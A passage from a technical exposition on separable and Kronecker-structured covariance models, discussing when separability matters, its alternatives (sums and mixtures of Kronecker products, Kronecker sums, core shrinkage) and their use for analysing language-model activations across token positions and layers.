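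Even when separability is false, a separable model can estimate a covariance more accurately than an unrestricted one. Take the design with 8 positions and 16 directions, and suppose v, the variance of the true core's eigenvalues, is 0.04. With 200 texts, a test based on T₃ would reject separability about 99% of the time. After whitening, the squared error of the separable estimate, divided by the 128 entries of the array, would be about 0.05, with 0.04 from the false assumption and 0.01 from sampling noise. The same error for the unrestricted estimate would be about 129/200, or 0.65, all from sampling noise. The unrestricted estimate becomes more accurate only with more than about 3,200 texts.

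The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to reject as support for separability when the test had little power. With 20 texts and the same departure, the test would reject only about 11% of the time. Even if T₃ equaled its null average exactly, the data would still be compatible with values of v up to about 0.16, so the whitened variances could typically differ from one by as much as 40%.

A rejection of separability can also be correct but irrelevant to the method, as with tensor component analysis and crosscoders. Even if every crosscoder feature had a single strength shared by all layers, thousands of features with different directions at each layer would normally produce a covariance that is not separable across layer and activation coordinate.

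### Alternatives to a separable covariance

If separability fails and the failure matters, the most general replacement is a sum of several Kronecker products Aᵣ ⊗ Bᵣ, the same expansion on which the non-separability index is based. Sung and Hoff call the smallest number of terms needed, R, the separability rank. To find the terms, the analyst rearranges the covariance into a matrix with one row per pair of positions and one column per pair of features, then computes its singular value decomposition. R is the rank of this matrix, so it is at most the smaller of p² and q².

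The factors can be hard to interpret because they need not be covariance matrices. For the slow and fast features, the singular value decomposition gives two products that sum exactly to the covariance. But the second feature factor has a positive diagonal entry for one feature and a negative one for the other, and a variance can't be negative. Even the sum of the largest few terms may not be a valid covariance matrix if the analyst drops the rest.

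The Kronecker sum is much more restrictive:

Σ = A ⊗ I + I ⊗ B

A Kronecker-sum covariance, Σ = A ⊗ I + I ⊗ B, has as many free parameters as a separable covariance. Park, Shedden and Zhou (2017), in *Non-separable covariance models for spatio-temporal data, with applications to neural encoding analysis*, derive it by adding two independent arrays, one with correlations only along the first axis (given by A) and one with correlations only along the second (given by B). Adding a constant to the diagonal of A and subtracting it from the diagonal of B leaves Σ unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the trace of one of the two matrices.

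Park and colleagues applied the model to hawkmoths in flight. For each moth, the array held about 500 measurements of turning force for each of several hundred wing strokes. One component had correlations over time within a stroke, and the other had correlations between strokes. The difference in timing between the nerve signals to the left and right flight muscles was related mainly to the first component, and more strongly once the model had accounted for the second.

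The Kronecker sum is less plausible for a language model's positions and layers because it makes any two entries that differ in both position and layer uncorrelated, whereas neighbouring tokens have related activations and the residual stream carries those activations from layer to layer.

A mixture of separable covariances is a sum of Kronecker products in which every Aᵣ and Bᵣ is itself a covariance matrix. It arises when the texts are of several types, each with mean zero and its own separable covariance, so the factors are easy to interpret. However, few covariances have this form. Song and Hero (2026), in *On Separability of Covariance in Multiway Data Analysis*, show that recognizing such a mixture is equivalent to deciding whether a quantum state is entangled.

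Results from that field imply that the fraction of covariances that are mixtures shrinks toward zero as arrays grow. Certifying that a given covariance is a mixture and finding the closest mixture are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm for either is fast in every case. These are worst-case results, and the proofs concern complex-valued arrays. In Song and Hero's experiments on artificial examples, two standard algorithms, Frank–Wolfe and gradient descent, often came close to the best mixture.

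For real-valued activations, an analyst can sometimes rule out a mixture without solving the hard problem. Because every Bᵣ is symmetric, swapping the two layer indices can't change the covariance:

Cov(Xᵢⱼ, Xₖₗ) = Cov(Xᵢₗ, Xₖⱼ)

In a separable covariance, or any mixture of them, the covariance between token 3 at layer 1 and token 4 at layer 2 must equal the covariance between token 4 at layer 1 and token 3 at layer 2. We might expect these to differ in a transformer, because attention lets token 3 at layer 1 influence token 4 at layer 2, but token 4 at layer 1 can't influence token 3 at layer 2. If they differ by more than sampling noise, no mixture of separable covariances is exactly right. A general sum of Kronecker products can represent the difference because its factors need not be symmetric.

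Hoff and colleagues propose a compromise that doesn't require choosing one of these forms. They keep the fitted separable covariance and move the sample core part of the way toward the identity, by an amount estimated from the data. The more the data support separability, the closer the result is to separable. In simulations under various conditions, this estimate had lower error than both the separable and the unrestricted estimates. It also led to fewer mistakes than either in a speech-recognition task. *Covariance Estimation for Matrix-variate Data via Fixed-rank Core Covariance Geometry* (2025) instead considers cores of a fixed low rank, which have far fewer free parameters than an unrestricted core.
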